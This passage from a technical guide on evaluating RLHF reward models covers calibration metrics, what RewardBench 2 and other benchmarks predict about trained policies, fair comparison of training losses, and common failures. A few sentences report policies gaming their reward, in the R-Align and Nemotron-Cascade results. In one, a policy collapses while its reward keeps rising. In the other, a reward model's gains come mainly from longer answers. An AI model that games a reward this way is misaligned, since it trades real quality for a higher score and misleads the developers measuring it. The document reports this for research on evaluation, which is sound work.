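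A developer can check calibration for scores as well as for probabilities. Among responses that a regression model scores near 4, the average rating should be near 4. Among pairs where a Bradley-Terry model gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, raters should prefer that response 80% of the time. Developers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, or with the log loss on held-out pairs, though both also depend on how well the model separates good responses from bad ones. Suppose two models each order 90 of 100 pairs correctly, but one always assigns a probability of 90% to the response it ranks higher and the other always assigns 99.9%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.09 and 0.10, but their log losses are 0.33 and 0.69. A model that gave every pair 50% would also have a log loss of 0.69.

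Metrics that score predicted probabilities favour losses that produce probabilities, sometimes unfairly. In Yan and colleagues' results for Web30K, the squared-error model has a cross-entropy of 12.3, while most other models have about 0.9. Giving the rounded grade all the probability and every other grade $10^{-12}$ produces this 12.3, since 44.7% of the predictions are wrong and each has a loss of 27.6. The figure therefore reflects how scores were converted to probabilities more than it reflects the model. Assuming a reasonable spread around each score would have given a much lower cross-entropy.

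### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people judge the results. This is expensive, so developers mostly rely on accuracy benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one and examines what its scores predict. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unused questions from real chatbot users. In five domains, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The sixth domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap larger than the spread among the right answers, so this domain tests the distances between scores as well as their order.

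The benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, and the models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar pattern for code and maths. However, Malik and colleagues used a weak language model to write the responses, because stronger ones answered so many prompts correctly that the choice mattered less.

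They also trained policies with PPO on 17 of their reward models. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones from the policy's own model family | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
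| Two trained on preferences for other prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

In these figures, benchmark scores and policy performance have a correlation of 0.72 across all 17 models. Without the three poor models, the correlation is −0.72, though for the same 14 models the benchmark's correlation with best-of-n performance is still 0.65. The negative correlation arises mainly because the Llama-based models had the highest scores and didn't suit this policy, not because accuracy harms a policy. Among the nine good models from the policy's own family, benchmark scores made almost no difference to the policy's performance. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own language model rather than use the top model itself.

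In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained it on each set with DPO, and collected 12,190 human votes comparing the resulting chatbots. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best, with a reported correlation of 0.77. With only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true correlation is probably lower than 0.77, because accuracy was the best of many measures they tried. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. How well it ranked 20 chatbots overall barely predicted the votes, perhaps because averaging over many answers hides errors on single ones.

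Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the regression model trained on HelpSteer2 that had led RewardBench in June 2024, was one of the nine reward models. The chatbot trained on its choices scored 1172 and Llama without the extra training scored 1178, a difference well within the error. The best chatbot scored 1216.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker link. They trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models, with three runs each, and used another reward model as a proxy for true quality. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

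Their explanation is that the effect of an error depends on the policy. In a simplified setting where the policy learns about each response separately, training pushes a response up in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy produces A 69% of the time, B 30% and D 1%. With the rater's grades, the push is 0.41 for B and 0.03 for D, so the policy moves mostly to B and can stay there for a long time because it almost never produces D. If the reward model wrongly gives B a 1, its accuracy falls but training speeds up, because the push becomes −0.01 for B and 0.04 for D and the policy moves towards D instead.

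One proposed alternative to plain accuracy does not count a wrongly ordered pair as an error when the worse response scores below the policy's average reward, since training moves the policy away from that response anyway. Model 1's mistake about B and C counts if the policy's average score is 3.3, but not if it is 4. This measure usually predicted the gains better than plain accuracy did, but still poorly.

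A policy can also improve and then get worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies using language models that write out a judgement as reward models. One policy's rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. Another policy, trained with an off-the-shelf judge, never came near 803 but was rated 542 at that step. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges did about equally well on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, but one of the policies trained with them collapsed while its reward kept rising. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model improved its policy's results mainly by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept answer length stable.

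A test on a policy should include several checkpoints and report the final quality as well as the peak. Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint for each reward model, so a late collapse wouldn't show in their table.

### Comparing two losses fairly

To compare two losses, a developer has to keep everything else equal, and some of the other choices matter more than the loss. Malik and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on the same preferences and the same language model, and changed only the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. These are the RewardBench 2 scores:

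| Learning rate | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The highest and lowest scores are 13.7 points apart. On the easier RewardBench, the losses in HelpSteer2-Preference differed by about 2 points. A second pass raises the score at the two lower learning rates and reduces it at the highest. According to Lambert, most developers train for one pass to avoid overfitting, but using one pass for every loss favours whichever trains the model fastest. Each loss should get its own search over learning rates and passes, with the same number of trials. The developer should use validation data, not the final benchmark, to choose the winner.

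Comparing losses also requires several random seeds. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of runs with identical settings, and the scores within each pair differ by 0.9 and 1.0 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, five runs per loss are enough to detect a difference of about one point.

A comparison of losses should use the same responses for each, with labels in the form each loss needs. People have to both rate and compare the responses, as they did for HelpSteer2-Preference, because converting ratings into pairs loses information. A developer with a fixed budget might prefer to equalise the time raters spend on each kind of label, since a comparison takes longer than a rating.

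Losses can also weight prompts differently. A prompt with nine responses gives 36 pairs and one with four gives 6, so the first prompt counts six times as much under a pairwise loss but 2.25 times as much under squared error. Lambert describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs so that every prompt counted equally.

The test should use prompts and raters that weren't in the training data. If the same three people label both sets, learning their personal tastes raises a model's score. Frick and colleagues used labels from 6,120 people for this reason. Even the best judge they tested agreed with only 68.6% of the votes, so a score of 65% on such data can be respectable. The developer should resample whole prompts when estimating uncertainty, because pairs that share a response aren't independent.

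### Common failures and first remedies

| Failure | Signs on held-out data | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunched in the middle | Ratings rise by clearly more than 1 point per point of score | Train longer or raise the learning rate, then rescale the scores |
| Scores stuck at a limit | Many outputs almost exactly at the limit, some with grades far from it | Switch to the matching loss and clip only at prediction time |
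| Thresholds drifting apart | Thresholds and scores keep growing, the ranking stays the same and the loss rises | Stop earlier, and penalise the thresholds and the network's weights |
| One rater dominating | Much larger errors on new raters, and different scores after refitting without that rater | Limit the rater's total weight, or fit a constant for each rater |
| Confident errors on pairs | High log loss despite good accuracy | Read the worst pairs and correct wrong labels, then fit a temperature |

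Scores should be somewhat more bunched than the ratings, because a model that predicts mean ratings can't predict the noise in them. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, the scores of a calibrated model with a squared error of 0.8 would have a standard deviation of 0.9, compared with 1.27 for the ratings. The table therefore uses the slope of a straight line fitted to predict ratings from scores, rather than the spread of the scores. The slope should be about 1. It is 1.09 for Model 1, which is fine, and 0.3 for Model 2, whose scores are far too spread out.

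Growing thresholds can be harmless as well. If raters nearly always agree, the held-out loss keeps falling as the scale grows.

To investigate confident errors, the developer can sort the wrongly ordered pairs by score difference, largest first, and read the first fifty. Some will have wrong labels. Others may share a pattern, such as the longer or more polite response wrongly scoring higher, and those call for new training pairs in which the response with that feature has the lower rating. Fitting a temperature on held-out pairs only lowers the model's confidence. In the earlier example of the model that is always 99.9% confident, dividing the score differences by about 3.1 lowers its confidence to 90% but leaves the same ten pairs in the wrong order.
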